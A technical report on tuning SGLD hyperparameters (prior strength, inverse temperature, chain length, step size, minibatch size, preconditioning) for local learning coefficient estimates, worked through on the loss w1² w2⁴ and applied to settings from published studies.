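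The warning is meant to stop users from exceeding the upper limit. The recommended range is meant to stop them from repeatedly strengthening the prior to control a runaway chain when a smaller step size would work. Neither prevents the chain from moving to a more degenerate minimum with the same loss. A chain that moves from (0, 1) to the line w2 = 0 does not reach a loss below its starting value, and it need not diverge. Its average loss settles and the estimate is positive and plausible, so none of the symptoms described in the advice would appear.

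In the example, the whole recommended range of γ is too weak for (0, 1) at n = 10⁶. The estimates rise from 0.25 at γ = 1 to 0.44 at γ = 10, and they become accurate only at about γ = 15. The recommendation works at the origin, where estimates in the same range lie between 0.20 and 0.24 and stronger priors make them worse. It therefore suits a point that is at least as degenerate as its surroundings, which is also the case the theory covers.

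Published choices of γ vary by many orders of magnitude. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) uses 1.0 and 5.0, which are within the recommended range. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses 0.01, and Wang and colleagues use 200, both with nβ = 30. The next table applies the two limits to some of these settings. The third column gives the curvature at which a direction loses half its contribution. The last column assumes that the unknown constant C is zero and gives the distance beyond which the prior would exclude a neighbour with Δλ = 1.

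| Study | γ and nβ | Curvature at half contribution | Exclusion distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* | 0.01 and 30 | 0.0003 | 26 |
| Lau and colleagues, deep linear networks with n = 10⁶ | 1 and 72,400 | 0.00001 | 4.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | 200 and 30 | 6.7 | 0.18 |

These distances are in the units of each network's own parameters, so they don't rank the studies by quality, but they do show that the settings with nβ = 30 make opposite compromises. With γ = 0.01, the prior leaves almost every curved direction intact but excludes only very distant neighbours. With γ = 200, it excludes much closer neighbours but discounts every direction with a curvature below about 7. Wang and colleagues put the largest curvature during training at about 5,000, so their steepest directions still counted in full, but this does not show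 how many others fell below the threshold.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure* and many other studies choose their settings by running a sweep and inspecting the results. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) had an unusually good criterion for its sweep. It uses localized sampling to estimate how much each training example influences the loss, and one can check such an estimate by leaving the example out and retraining. The sweep covered values of γ from 0.01 to 10⁶ on a small model, and the estimates agreed best with retraining at γ = 5,000. That value need not suit learning coefficients, but it is far outside the range from 1 to 10. For the learning coefficient of a nonlinear network, there is usually no comparable ground truth against which to tune γ.

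Sometimes no value of γ satisfies both limits. In w1² w2⁴ this happens when b is small, because the lower limit rises as 1/b² while the upper limit falls as b⁴. Ji and colleagues report a related difficulty in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Under standard localization, sampling moved each weight by several times its magnitude and changed the model's predictions. When the prior was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the sampler explored only the prior.

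They separate the two functions of γ. They vary one component of the model at a time, confine the samples to an explicit region where the predictions stay the same, and keep a Gaussian prior inside it. They also calculate what a purely quadratic loss would give on the same samples, which shows how much of an estimate comes from curvature alone. In principle, a sharp boundary avoids the conflict between the limits because it can exclude distant parameters without adding stiffness near w*. But preserved predictions are not enough to determine where to draw the boundary, since two minima on the same connected set can give identical predictions and still have different coefficients, as (0, 1) and the origin do.

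## Inverse temperature and sample size: the smallest distance that can be resolved

If no γ satisfies both limits, a larger nβ can still separate the two points, because the estimate then depends on the loss at a finer scale. The estimate is the average of nβK over the localized posterior, where K is the excess loss, so a typical sample has K of about λ/(nβ). The factor 1/(nβ) is about 0.000014 for n = 10⁶ and β = 1/log n, but 0.033 for nβ = 30, which is more than two thousand times larger.

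The numbers for w1² w2⁴ are again calculations, under the same assumptions as before.

### The estimate as a slope

Write t for nβ again and let Z be the normalizing constant of the localized posterior,

Z(t) = ∫ exp(−tK(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²) dw.

Differentiating Z with respect to t brings down a factor −K, which gives

−d log Z / d log t = t E[K].

The right side is the estimate, so the estimate is the slope of −log Z against log(nβ). *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) states the same identity as a derivative of the free energy. If a single region dominates and m = 1, then at large t, Z is proportional to t^(−λ) and the graph is a straight line with slope λ.

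With a more degenerate minimum P at distance r, Z is roughly a sum of two power laws:

Z(t) ≈ c t^(−λ(w*)) + c_P t^(−λ(P)) exp(−γr²/2).

If p is the share of the second term, the slope is (1 − p) λ(w*) + p λ(P). The ratio p/(1 − p) grows as t^Δλ, where Δλ = λ(w*) − λ(P). As nβ rises, the slope therefore moves from the higher coefficient, λ(w*), to the lower one, λ(P).

This change can be very gradual. For p to go from 10% to 90%, t^Δλ must grow by a factor of 81. This requires nβ to grow by a factor of 81 if Δλ = 1, and by 81⁴, or about 43 million, if Δλ = 1/4. Across most of that range, the estimate lies between the two coefficients.

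### More data at a fixed γ

The table gives the estimate at (0, 1), where the true coefficient is 0.50, for β = 1/log n.

| n | nβ | γ = 5 | γ = 10 | γ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 7.2 × 10⁴ | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 10⁸ | 5.4 × 10⁶ | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10⁸ | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 10¹² | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

In every column, more data eventually makes the estimate worse. With γ = 10, the formula for the ratio of the weights gives the two regions equal weight near n = 10⁸. The formula assumes that the region around (0, 1) is narrow, which is only roughly true at this γ. The estimate from the exact integral is 0.40 at n = 10⁸ and passes 3/8, halfway between the two coefficients, near n = 6 × 10⁸. With γ = 100, the crossover would need an nβ of about 10⁸⁴, so it doesn't matter in practice.

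A modest increase in γ prevents the decline. From the condition for excluding a neighbour, γ must grow at least like

(2Δλ/r²) log n.

For (0, 1) this is ½ log n, which grows by about 1.2 with each tenfold increase in data. Keeping the neighbour's weight at a hundredth of the starting point's requires γ ≈ 17 at n = 10⁶ and γ ≈ 24 at n = 10¹². The upper limit on γ rises almost in proportion to n, so the usable range widens and more data helps, provided that γ is also increased.

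Setting γ = κ log n for a constant κ fixes the radius of the neighbourhood in the limit, so the prior excludes only neighbours farther away than √(2Δλ/κ). Every point is eventually resolved only if γ grows faster than log n.

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* compares SGLD with a sampler that uses full gradients and corrects discretization errors, in a small ReLU network with γ fixed at 1.0 and n raised from 100 to 100,000. The two samplers agreed at every n. This is good evidence that minibatches did little harm, but it does not test for the crossover. Both samplers are designed to sample from the same localized posterior, so a degenerate neighbour would lower both estimates equally.

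### The sixth-power limit

How close to the origin can a point (0, b) lie before no γ works? For a rough answer, compare the two limits on γ. Excluding the line w2 = 0 requires γ to be above about log(nβ)/(2b²). The curvature at (0, b) is 2b⁴, so preserving its contribution requires γ to be well below 2b⁴nβ. The two limits meet when

b⁶ ≈ log(nβ)/(4nβ).

At n = 10⁶ this gives b ≈ 0.18, or 0.23 without the factor of 4. The usable range of γ shrinks to zero at this value of b, so the practical limit must be somewhat larger.

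We can also derive the dependence on b exactly by substituting w = bv, which moves the starting point from (0, b) to (0, 1). The loss w1² w2⁴ has total degree six, so nβK(w) becomes nβb⁶K(v), and the prior strength γ becomes γb². The estimate at (0, b) therefore equals the estimate at (0, 1) with these rescaled values. If we choose the best γ for each point, accuracy depends only on nβb⁶. The logarithm in the rough formula drops out because the constant C in the lower limit also depends on b.

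The next table gives the best that any γ can do at n = 10⁶.

| b | nβb⁶ | Best γ | Estimate (true value 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,130 | about 140 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 296 | about 165 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 53 | about 180 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 4.6 | none | never above 0.25 |

The best estimate at b = 0.3 is about halfway between the two coefficients. At b = 0.2, a weak prior lets the samples reach the line w2 = 0, a strong prior hides the curvature, and no prior strength in between avoids both problems. The smallest distance that can be resolved at this sample size is therefore between 0.2 and 0.3 for telling which coefficient is closer, and about 0.5 for getting an accurate value.

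To bring the limit ten times closer to the origin, nβ must be a million times larger. With β = 1/log n, n itself must grow by slightly more than that, because β shrinks as n grows. A best estimate of 3/8 takes about a billion examples at b = 0.1 and about 2 × 10¹² at b = 0.03.

These distances assume that we can choose γ separately for each point. If we use the same γ at (0, b) and the origin, it must be small enough for the quartic direction at the origin. With γ = 5, the estimate at the origin is 0.22, and the estimate at (0, b) reaches about 0.49 only when b is roughly 1.8. The points must therefore be several times farther apart for the same settings to give accurate estimates at both.

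The sixth power is specific to this loss. For w1² w2^(2k) the same substitution gives nβ b^(2k+2), so a flatter neighbour is harder to resolve. With k = 3, making the smallest resolvable distance ten times smaller requires increasing nβ by a factor of 10⁸. This distance also depends on the units of the parameters. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the true coefficient unchanged, but stress that this holds only because the coefficient is a limit. At a finite nβ, a rescaling changes both b and the effect of a given γ. A smallest resolvable distance of 0.3 for this loss therefore does not apply to distances between the weights of a real network.

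### Where β = 1/log n comes from

Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n, and *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* does the same. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), a study of networks trained to satisfy physical equations, still uses this value.

Watanabe chose this inverse temperature to estimate the free energy, not to resolve neighbouring minima, and it matches the β that gives the free energy exactly only in the limit of large n. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2015) calls finding the exact β "a challenging task" and characterizes that β as the one whose tempered posterior is equally far, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, from the prior and from the ordinary posterior.

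Watanabe also gives the size of the deviation:

β* = (1/log n) (1 + U_n/√(2λ log n) + smaller terms),

where U_n is the same random variable as in his main theorem. For λ = 1/4 and n = 10⁶, the ideal β could typically differ from 1/log n by up to 38% from one data set to another. This matters less for estimating λ, since any β = β₀/log n with a constant β₀ gives the right coefficient in the limit.

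Raising β therefore improves resolution, but it also makes the estimate more sensitive to the randomness of the training data. At n = 10⁶, raising β from 1/log n to 1 multiplies nβ by 13.8 but reduces the smallest resolvable distance by a factor of only 1.5, because the distance enters to the sixth power.

### Imai's correction

Toru Imai calculated part of that effect in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*. In earlier experiments, the criterion (WBIC) had tended to overestimate the log marginal likelihood, which is minus the free energy. Imai showed that the expected value of WBIC contains an extra constant, the singular fluctuation ν(β). This constant is the large-n limit of the expected value of (β/2)V, where V is the sum over training examples of the variance of each example's log-likelihood under the tempered posterior.

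When the loss is measured from the population minimum, the same expansion implies that the learning coefficient estimate averages

λ − βν(β),

apart from terms that vanish faster than β. At β = 1/log n, it is therefore too low by ν/log n. Imai works out a model with one unknown mean and normally distributed data, for which λ and ν are both 1/2. At n = 10⁶ the average estimate would be 0.46. At β = 1 it would be zero, because the fitted mean has a lower training loss than the true mean, and this exactly offsets the average rise in loss around the fit.

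Imai corrects WBIC by estimating ν from the same samples and subtracting it. He tested this on two linear regressions with 42 measurements of pine timber, where the exact log marginal likelihood is known. For one model, the exact value was −310.13, WBIC averaged −308.09, and the corrected version averaged −310.10. For the other, the correction removed about two thirds of the error. He also tested it on a singular model, a mixture of two normal distributions fitted to data from a single normal distribution. There, the correction removed a little over half of the gap between WBIC and a Monte Carlo reference value at both n = 50 and n = 200.

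These tests concern the marginal likelihood of a whole model, not a local coefficient. In practice, the local estimator also measures loss relative to its value at the trained parameters, which shifts the result in the opposite direction. Watanabe shows that the two effects cancel for regular models, so WBIC equals nL_n at the training minimum plus (d/2) log n, up to a vanishing error. He does not show this for singular models, so the error may differ between two points with different coefficients, and subtracting one estimate from the other may not remove it.

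### A fixed nβ of 30

Wang and colleagues use β = 30/n in their study of attention heads, the transformer components that move information between positions in a text. This keeps nβ at 30 however much data there is, so extra data never pushes the estimate towards a more degenerate neighbour. Extra data doesn't improve resolution either, because the volume law describes the limit of small loss tolerances and a fixed nβ never approaches that limit.

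For w1² w2⁴, the distance at which the best estimate is halfway between the coefficients rises from 0.3 at nβ = 72,400 to 1.1 at nβ = 30. At nβ = 30, no γ gives an estimate above about 0.33 at (0, 1). Wang and colleagues' γ of 200 gives 0.12 there, and the γ of 0.01 from *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, which also has nβ = 30, gives 0.25. Because of the units, these values are weak evidence about the accuracy of either study, but they show that a small nβ narrows the range of γ that works well.

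Wang and colleagues expect their estimates to rank components correctly by true coefficient, but they do not claim that the absolute values are accurate. A small nβ can make the ranking wrong too. The true coefficient is 1/2 at (0, 0.5) and 1/4 at (3, 0). With γ = 200, the estimates at these two points are about 0.01 and 0.02 when nβ = 30, which is the wrong order, and 0.48 and 0.23 when nβ = 72,400. At nβ = 30, the prior confines the samples so tightly that the estimates mostly reflect how steep the loss is nearby.

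### Estimating λ from more than one β

Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, tested Watanabe's two-temperature estimate on the same normal mixture, whose true coefficient is 0.75, with 1,000 simulated data sets at each sample size. With β at 1/log n and 2/log n, the mean estimate fell from 0.86 at n = 50 to 0.78 at n = 1,000, where the standard deviation was 0.14. When the second β was only 10% above the first, the mean at n = 1,000 was 0.80, but the standard deviation was 0.89, larger than the true coefficient. Imai also tried a version that needs less computation because it samples at one β and reweights the samples to imitate the other. With the second β twice the first, this version gave 1.03 at n = 1,000.

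The two values of β should therefore be far apart, but near a more degenerate neighbour the slope of −log Z can change between them. In the two-region approximation, the two-temperature estimate for two close values of β exceeds the ordinary estimate by (Δλ)² p(1 − p). The two-temperature estimate doesn't need a baseline loss, but the neighbour still affects it. The same is true of estimates based on the variance of the loss, which correspond to the limit where the two temperatures are equal.

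One could instead repeat the ordinary estimate at several values of β with γ fixed. If the estimate falls as nβ rises, the samples may be shifting towards a more degenerate neighbour. If it rises, the prior may still be hiding some of the curvature. A fall is easier to detect when Δλ is larger, because the estimate falls by (Δλ)² p(1 − p) for each unit of log(nβ). Even at p = 1/2, where the fall is steepest, a tenfold increase in nβ lowers the estimate by only about 0.04 when Δλ = 1/4, but can lower it by about 0.5 when Δλ = 1.

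A rising estimate can also come from the multiplicity. For the cross-shaped loss (w1 w2)², Cai derives the exact estimate at the centre under a Gaussian prior. When nβ is much larger than γ², it is close to

1/2 − 1/(log(16nβ/γ²) − 0.577).

With γ = 1 and nβ = 72,400, this gives 0.43. Increasing nβ a millionfold raises it only to 0.46, still below the true value of 1/2.

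## Chain length and step size: how far the sampler travels

The estimates so far are for a sampler that draws exactly from the localized posterior. A real chain starts at w* and takes a limited number of small steps, so it may stop long before it reaches a degenerate neighbour, even if most of the posterior mass is near that neighbour. The step size η and chain length T therefore also localize the estimate, sometimes much more strongly than γ does.

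The numbers for w1² w2⁴ are again calculations. Unless stated otherwise, they use the population loss and n = 10⁶, so nβ is about 72,400.

### Two limits on distance

Take a coordinate x, measured from w*, along which the loss does not change. The SGLD update then reduces to

x_(k+1) = (1 − ηγ/2) x_k + noise with variance η.

For small ηγ, the variance of x after k steps is (1 − exp(−ηγk))/γ. Early in the run this is close to ηk, so the chain spreads about √(ηk), as it would without a prior. The prior takes about 2/(ηγ) steps to pull a displaced coordinate most of the way back. In a much longer chain, the spread settles at the prior width, 1/√γ. The chain's spread in any one flat direction is therefore limited to the smaller of √(ηT) and 1/√γ.

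To apply this to published settings, we need to know how each paper defines step size. Some authors define it so that the noise has variance 2η, in which case the same η carries the random walk √2 times as far. Lau et al. and Hitchcock and Hoogland use the update above, as does *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*. However, the last paper's formula for the posterior omits the factor 1/2 in front of γ, which implies a narrower prior than its update does.

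The table applies the two limits to experiments by Lau and colleagues.

| Network | γ | η | Steps | √(ηT) | Prior width | Steps until the prior acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear, about 1,000 parameters | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 0.07 | 1 | 4 million |
| Deep linear, about 100 million parameters | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 0.03 | 1 | 100 million |
| ResNet18 image classifier | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 | 0.02 | 1 | 10 million |
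| ReLU network on handwritten digits | 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 400 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 2,000 |
| Two-layer language model | 100 | 10⁻³ | 200 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 20 |

In the deep linear networks, the chains are 400 to 2,000 times too short for the prior to take effect, so setting γ to zero would have changed these estimates very little. The exclusion distance of 4.7 calculated earlier from γ = 1 assumes a far longer chain. In the language model, the prior takes effect within a tenth of the run, so γ localizes the chain. Wang and colleagues studied a similar language model with γ = 200, which would take effect after about ten steps at a step size of 10⁻³.

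### A short chain acts like a strong prior

A short chain also affects the directions in which the loss does rise. In a direction with curvature h, the chain starts at the bottom of the valley and needs time to spread up its sides. If we ignore the prior, the direction's contribution to the estimate at step T is

½ (1 − exp(−ηnβhT)).

The correct contribution is 1/2, and steep directions reach it quickly. The corresponding formula for a prior was ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ). For small h the two formulas agree if γ = 1/(ηT), so a finite chain affects these directions much like a prior of strength 1/(ηT). For the deep linear networks, 1/(ηT) is between 200 and 1,000, although the nominal γ was 1 and the recommended range is 1 to 10. In the largest of these networks, a direction contributes half the correct amount at a curvature of about 0.01, roughly 700 times the threshold for γ = 1.

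A finite chain can exclude distant points, as a prior does, while suppressing less of the contribution from curvature near w*. When nβh is three times the prior strength, a direction with curvature h makes 75% of its full contribution to the estimate under a real prior and 95% under a chain of the matching length.

### The two times that matter for w1² w2⁴

Suppose that the chain starts at (0, b). It first has to spread out across the line of minima, in the w1 direction. Near w2 = b, each step shrinks w1 by a fraction ηnβb⁴, so the spread reaches equilibrium after roughly

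1/(ηnβb⁴) steps.

Meanwhile the chain moves along the line of minima, where the loss is zero. This motion is a random walk with a drift towards the origin, which arises because w1 varies randomly and the valley is wider near the origin. Once w1 is in equilibrium, the average of w1² is 1/(2nβw2⁴). The loss term in the update for w2 is (η/2) · 4nβ w1² w2³, and substituting this average gives a drift of η/w2 per step.

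We can now find the average time to the origin. In one step, the drift changes w2² by −2η on average and the noise adds η, for a net change of −η. Since w2² starts at b², the chain reaches the origin after an average of

b²/η steps.

This approximation ignores the prior. At γ = 1 and b = 1, the prior matters little, lowering the average time to about 0.7/η by preventing long excursions in the other direction. With a strong prior (γ = 40 and b = 1), the average time is about 15,000 times as long as without a prior.

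Under the same approximation, w2 follows a Bessel process, which gives the full distribution of arrival times. The probability that the chain has reached the origin by step T equals the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds b²/(ηT). Half of all chains arrive within 0.42 b²/η steps, and 1% arrive within 0.088 b²/η steps.

The estimate rises towards the point's own coefficient, 1/2, stays there only between these two times, and then falls towards 1/4 as the chain moves onto the line w2 = 0. The next table gives this plateau for η = 10⁻⁷, one of the step sizes in the deep linear tests. The plateau starts when the contribution from w1 reaches 95% of its final value and ends when 1% of chains have reached the origin.

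| b | Start of plateau (steps) | End of plateau (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 880,000 |
| 0.5 | 3,300 | 220,000 |
| 0.3 | 26,000 | 79,000 |
| 0.2 | 130,000 | none: 1% arrive by 35,000 |

The values in the last two rows are approximate because the derivation assumes that w1 adjusts much faster than w2 moves. At b = 0.3 the estimate never quite settles at 0.50.

The second time divided by the first is nβb⁶, the same quantity that limited the resolvable distance when we tuned γ. The step size η cancels because reducing it slows both processes by the same factor, so tuning η cannot create a plateau when nβb⁶ is too small.

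At b = 1, a chain of 50,000 steps ends well inside the plateau and returns about 0.50. The exact localized posterior with γ = 1 gives 0.25 at the same point. The short chain's estimate is correct because the chain has not converged to that posterior, which is its target distribution.

Unlike a fixed γ, a fixed ηT does not eventually fail as n grows, because the time to reach the origin does not depend on nβ.

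### Many directions can make the drift much faster

The distance √(ηT) can badly understate how far a chain gets in a large network. In the example, only one direction becomes flatter towards the origin. Replace w1² by a sum of D squares, so that the loss is (u1² + … + uD²) w2⁴. Each of the D directions adds its own drift of η/w2, and the average time to reach w2 = 0 falls to

b² / ((2D − 1)η) steps.

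With D = 1,000, b = 1 and η = 10⁻⁷, this is about 5,000 steps, compared with 10 million for D = 1. A 50,000-step chain would therefore reach the degenerate line early in the run, although a random walk of the same number of steps covers only 0.07. A prior with γ = 1 is far too weak to prevent the move. If the first 90% of the chain is discarded as burn-in, the whole move happens before any samples are kept.

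In general, if the steep directions are in equilibrium, the drift per step is η/4 times the rate at which the sum of the logarithms of their curvatures falls along the set of minima. This rate could be large in a network with millions of parameters, and η, γ and T do not determine it. The values of √(ηT) in the first table therefore give only the spread from noise, and a chain that drifts can go much farther.

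### Whether extra steps are harmless

Lau and colleagues advise users to lengthen the chain until the loss stops rising. They write that too few steps can lead to an underestimate, while too many waste time but "will not degrade accuracy."

This is good advice at the origin of w1² w2⁴. A chain that starts there has to spread in both coordinates before the loss confines it, which takes well over (nβ)^(−1/3)/η steps (240,000 at η = 10⁻⁷). After 50,000 steps the estimate is about 0.02, far below the true value of 0.25, and more steps bring it closer.

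Extra steps eventually make the estimate at (0, 1) worse. It is about 0.50 after 50,000 steps, but a third of the chains have reached the origin by 3 million steps, and 80% have by 10 million. A longer run approximates the localized posterior better, but with γ = 1, averaging over that posterior gives the wrong value for this point. The advice is therefore safe when no point the chain could reach is more degenerate than the starting point, or when γ is strong enough to keep the chain away from any that are.

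The two points also need different chain lengths. At 50,000 steps the estimates are 0.50 and 0.02. They are in the correct order, but the gap between them is almost twice the true gap. A length that suits both points must be well above 240,000 steps and below about 880,000, which is a narrow range even at a distance of 1.

### Burn-in and the loss trace

Lau and colleagues warn that the loss trace must be flat before sampling begins, since even a slow upward slope can mean a large underestimate of the local learning coefficient. In their deep linear and ResNet18 experiments, they discarded the first 90% of each chain.

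Burn-in removes the early samples, in which the loss is still too low, but the samples it keeps are the farthest from w*. In a flat direction, the last 10% of a chain has a root-mean-square displacement about 1.4 times that of the whole chain. If the chain can reach a degenerate neighbour, heavy burn-in makes the estimate more likely to reflect that neighbour rather than w*.

Discarding most of the chain as burn-in also makes the estimate noisier. On the plateau at (0, 1), nβK has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, and with η = 10⁻⁷ its values stay correlated over about 140 steps. The last 5,000 steps of a 50,000-step chain therefore give a standard error of about 0.12, while the last 45,000 would give 0.04. A burn-in of a few hundred steps would be enough here, but a large network may need much more because its flattest curved directions equilibrate slowly.

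A trace can be flat even after the chain has moved away from w*. It is flat both on the plateau at 1/2 and after the move to 1/4. In a large network, the chain's continued spread along slow directions raises the loss while drift towards flatter minima lowers it, and the two trends can partly cancel. It helps to plot the whole trace, including burn-in, and look for a fall after the initial rise.

For ResNet18, Lau and colleagues tuned the sampler once for each set of experiments and manually removed the rare estimates that were negative or had diverged. That filter would not remove an estimate from a chain that had drifted to a more degenerate minimum.

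### Choosing the step size

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain does not equilibrate and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate is too high or the chain diverges numerically.

For a quadratic direction we can calculate the second error. Discrete steps multiply the direction's contribution by

1 / (1 − ηnβh/4),

if γ is negligible. The overestimate is 10% when ηnβh is about 0.36, and the chain diverges when ηnβh reaches 4. The steepest direction therefore limits η, while the flattest curved direction determines how many steps the chain needs.

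Lau and colleagues found that larger networks tend to need smaller steps, and therefore longer chains. In their deep linear tests, η fell by a factor of 25 from the smallest networks to the largest, but the number of steps rose only fivefold. The product ηT therefore fell from 0.005 to 0.001, so localization changed with model size even though γ was nominally 1 throughout. If the number of steps rises in inverse proportion to η, ηT stays the same and only the numerical error shrinks.

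They recommend checking for numerical error with a method from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). MALA proposes the same kind of step as SGLD but accepts it only with a certain probability, which corrects for the finite step size. They calculate this probability without rejecting any steps, and suggest calculating it on about one step in twenty to save time. The average acceptance probability should lie between 0.90 and 0.95.

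The published recipe needs two corrections. Its advice is to increase the step size when acceptance is below this range and to consider decreasing it when acceptance is above. This is backwards, since low acceptance means the steps are too large. The recipe also uses the convention in which the noise has variance 2η, so the step size in its formula should be half the SGLD step size.

The check is stricter when there are more steep directions. For d directions with equal curvature, an acceptance rate of 0.9 corresponds to ηnβh of about d^(−1/3). With a million directions, ηnβh is about 0.01 and the overestimate is 0.25%. With a single steep direction, ηnβh is about 1, and that direction contributes 0.67 instead of 0.50. This error of 0.17 is two thirds of the gap between the coefficients in our example, so an acceptable average acceptance rate does not guarantee that an estimate can separate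 two neighbours.

The acceptance rate also doesn't show when the sampler has drifted to a more degenerate minimum. The loss is flatter there, so numerical errors are smaller and acceptance is higher.

### Minibatch noise

SGLD calculates each gradient from a minibatch, which adds noise beyond the noise it injects deliberately. Let C be the variance of the gradient across training examples in some direction, and M the number of examples in a batch. The extra noise, relative to the injected noise, is

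η (nβ)² C / (4M).

Along a set of minima that all give the same predictions, each example's loss is constant, so C is zero in that direction and the extra noise does not speed up the random walk. In directions across the set, the noise widens the spread of the samples and raises the estimate. For w1² w2⁴, this wider spread would also speed up the drift toward the origin, because the drift is proportional to w1².

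Minibatch noise can raise the estimate substantially. If the model's probabilities match the data, C equals the curvature h at a minimum. At (0, 1), with h = 2, η = 10⁻⁷ and batches of 500, minibatch noise is about half as strong as the injected noise, which would raise the estimate from 0.50 to about 0.76. The error from the finite step size is less than 1% at the same settings. Reducing η tenfold would reduce the minibatch error to about 5%.

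The deep linear tests by Lau and colleagues avoided most of this noise because the true network generated their labels without label noise, which makes each example's gradient exactly zero at a minimum of the loss. The small ReLU network in which SGLD agreed with MALA also had noiseless labels, so that agreement is weaker evidence about networks trained on real data, where the gradients of single examples are usually not zero at a minimum. A small nβ such as 30 reduces the problem, because the extra noise grows with the square of nβ.

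Lau and colleagues also shuffle the data once and use the batches in a fixed order. The gradient errors roughly cancel over a full pass, which helps in directions where the sampler moves slowly compared with one pass. With a million examples and batches of 500, a pass takes 2,000 steps. The spread across the minima at (0, 1) equilibrates in about 140 steps, which is too fast to benefit from this cancellation.

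Minibatches can also affect the baseline loss. Hitchcock and Hoogland subtract the loss of a single batch at the starting point. For a batch of 500 examples, multiplying by nβ magnifies the sampling error of that loss to about 3,200 times the standard deviation of the loss across examples. When labels are noisy, a baseline calculated on the full training set is much safer.

### How preconditioning changes distances

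A preconditioned sampler uses different step sizes for different parameters. The version of SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning that Hitchcock and Hoogland tested keeps a running average v of each parameter's squared gradient and uses the step size

η / (√v + a),

where a is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Parameters with small gradients take larger steps. Hitchcock and Hoogland found this sampler less sensitive to η than plain SGLD. When the step size was too large in a small language model, it visibly failed with undefined values, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates.

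Preconditioning also makes the chain move farther along a set of minima relative to its spread across it. At (0, 1), the typical gradient is about 0.0053 in w1 and 0.00005 in w2. If a is negligible and we ignore minibatch noise, w2 takes steps about 110 times as large as those of w1, and the ratio of the two time scales falls from 72,400 to about 660. The plateau at this distance is much shorter but still exists. Closer to the origin, it disappears sooner than with plain SGLD. A larger a weakens the effect of preconditioning. The distance a preconditioned chain travels therefore has to be calculated from each parameter's actual step sizes instead of √(ηT).

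A constant preconditioner need not change the distribution that the chain samples, provided it scales the noise variance along with the gradient and the prior. The update in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* scales all three. Lau and colleagues' printed version scales only the gradient and the prior, which changes the effective temperature in each direction. RMSProp step sizes also vary during the run. Where they depend on the chain's position, an exact sampler needs an additional drift term, which the pseudocode from Hitchcock and Hoogland omits.

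### Missing guarantees and the effective support

Convergence theorems for SGLD do not determine how long a chain should be for a network with degenerate minima. Most assume that the gradient of the log posterior grows at most linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the training loss of a deep linear network with N layers is, with probability one, a polynomial of degree 2N. Its gradient grows like distance to the power 2N − 1, so the assumption holds only for a single layer, where the minimum is not degenerate. Other theorems instead assume a bound involving an auxiliary function, but Hitchcock and Hoogland show that this bound also fails with more than one layer.

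Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a negative result, a 2011 theorem by Martin Hutzenthaler and colleagues that the full-gradient version of the algorithm diverges if the gradient grows faster than linearly. The example shows how this can be irrelevant to a short run. With η = 10⁻⁷, the steps in w1 become unstable when w2 exceeds about 4. A chain that starts at (0, 1) and runs forever will eventually get there, even with a prior of γ = 1. But in 50,000 steps it typically moves 0.07 along the line of minima, so it has practically no chance of reaching the unstable region.

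A useful theorem would therefore have to describe what a chain does over a limited time near its starting point. Hitchcock and Hoogland call for such local guarantees and mention a 2017 paper in which Yuchen Zhang and colleagues analyze how SGLD enters and leaves local minima during optimization.

For w1² w2⁴, we can partly answer their open question of what determines a chain's "effective support". Across the line of minima, the loss sets the width of the explored region once the chain has equilibrated. Along the line, noise carries the chain a distance set by the smaller of √(ηT) and 1/√γ, and the drift towards flatter minima adds to it. In a trained network, this drift is unknown. One can record how far the chain moves from w*, but a large total distance may consist of harmless movement in millions of flat directions, and a small one may include the few steps that matter. Repeating the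 estimate at several chain lengths, with η and γ fixed, is more informative. A plateau would appear as an estimate that rises and then holds steady over a wide range of T, although a chain that reached a degenerate neighbour before the end of the shortest run could produce the same pattern.

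## Tests at points whose local coefficient is known

Testing directly whether SGLD can tell neighbouring minima apart requires two minima of the same network that are close together and have different, exactly known coefficients. The benchmarks in this section provide exact coefficients, or at least lower bounds, but the points they compare are far apart, belong to different networks or differ in loss. Numbers without a named source are this report's own calculations.

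### Models with two parameters

In the first version of their paper, Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on regression models of the form y = w1^j w2^k x + noise. The input x is standard normal, the noise has variance 1/4, and the true parameter is the origin, so the excess loss is 2 w1^(2j) w2^(2k). They used 1,000 examples and chains of 10,000 steps with full-data gradients, all starting at the origin. They also ran a conventional Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampler for comparison. The table gives the mean estimates for four of the models, including the cross and the loss w1² w2⁴.

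| Excess loss, up to a constant | True λ | MCMC | SGLD, η = 10⁻⁴ | SGLD, η = 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1² | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| w1² w2² | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| w1² w2⁴ | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| w1² w2⁶ | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

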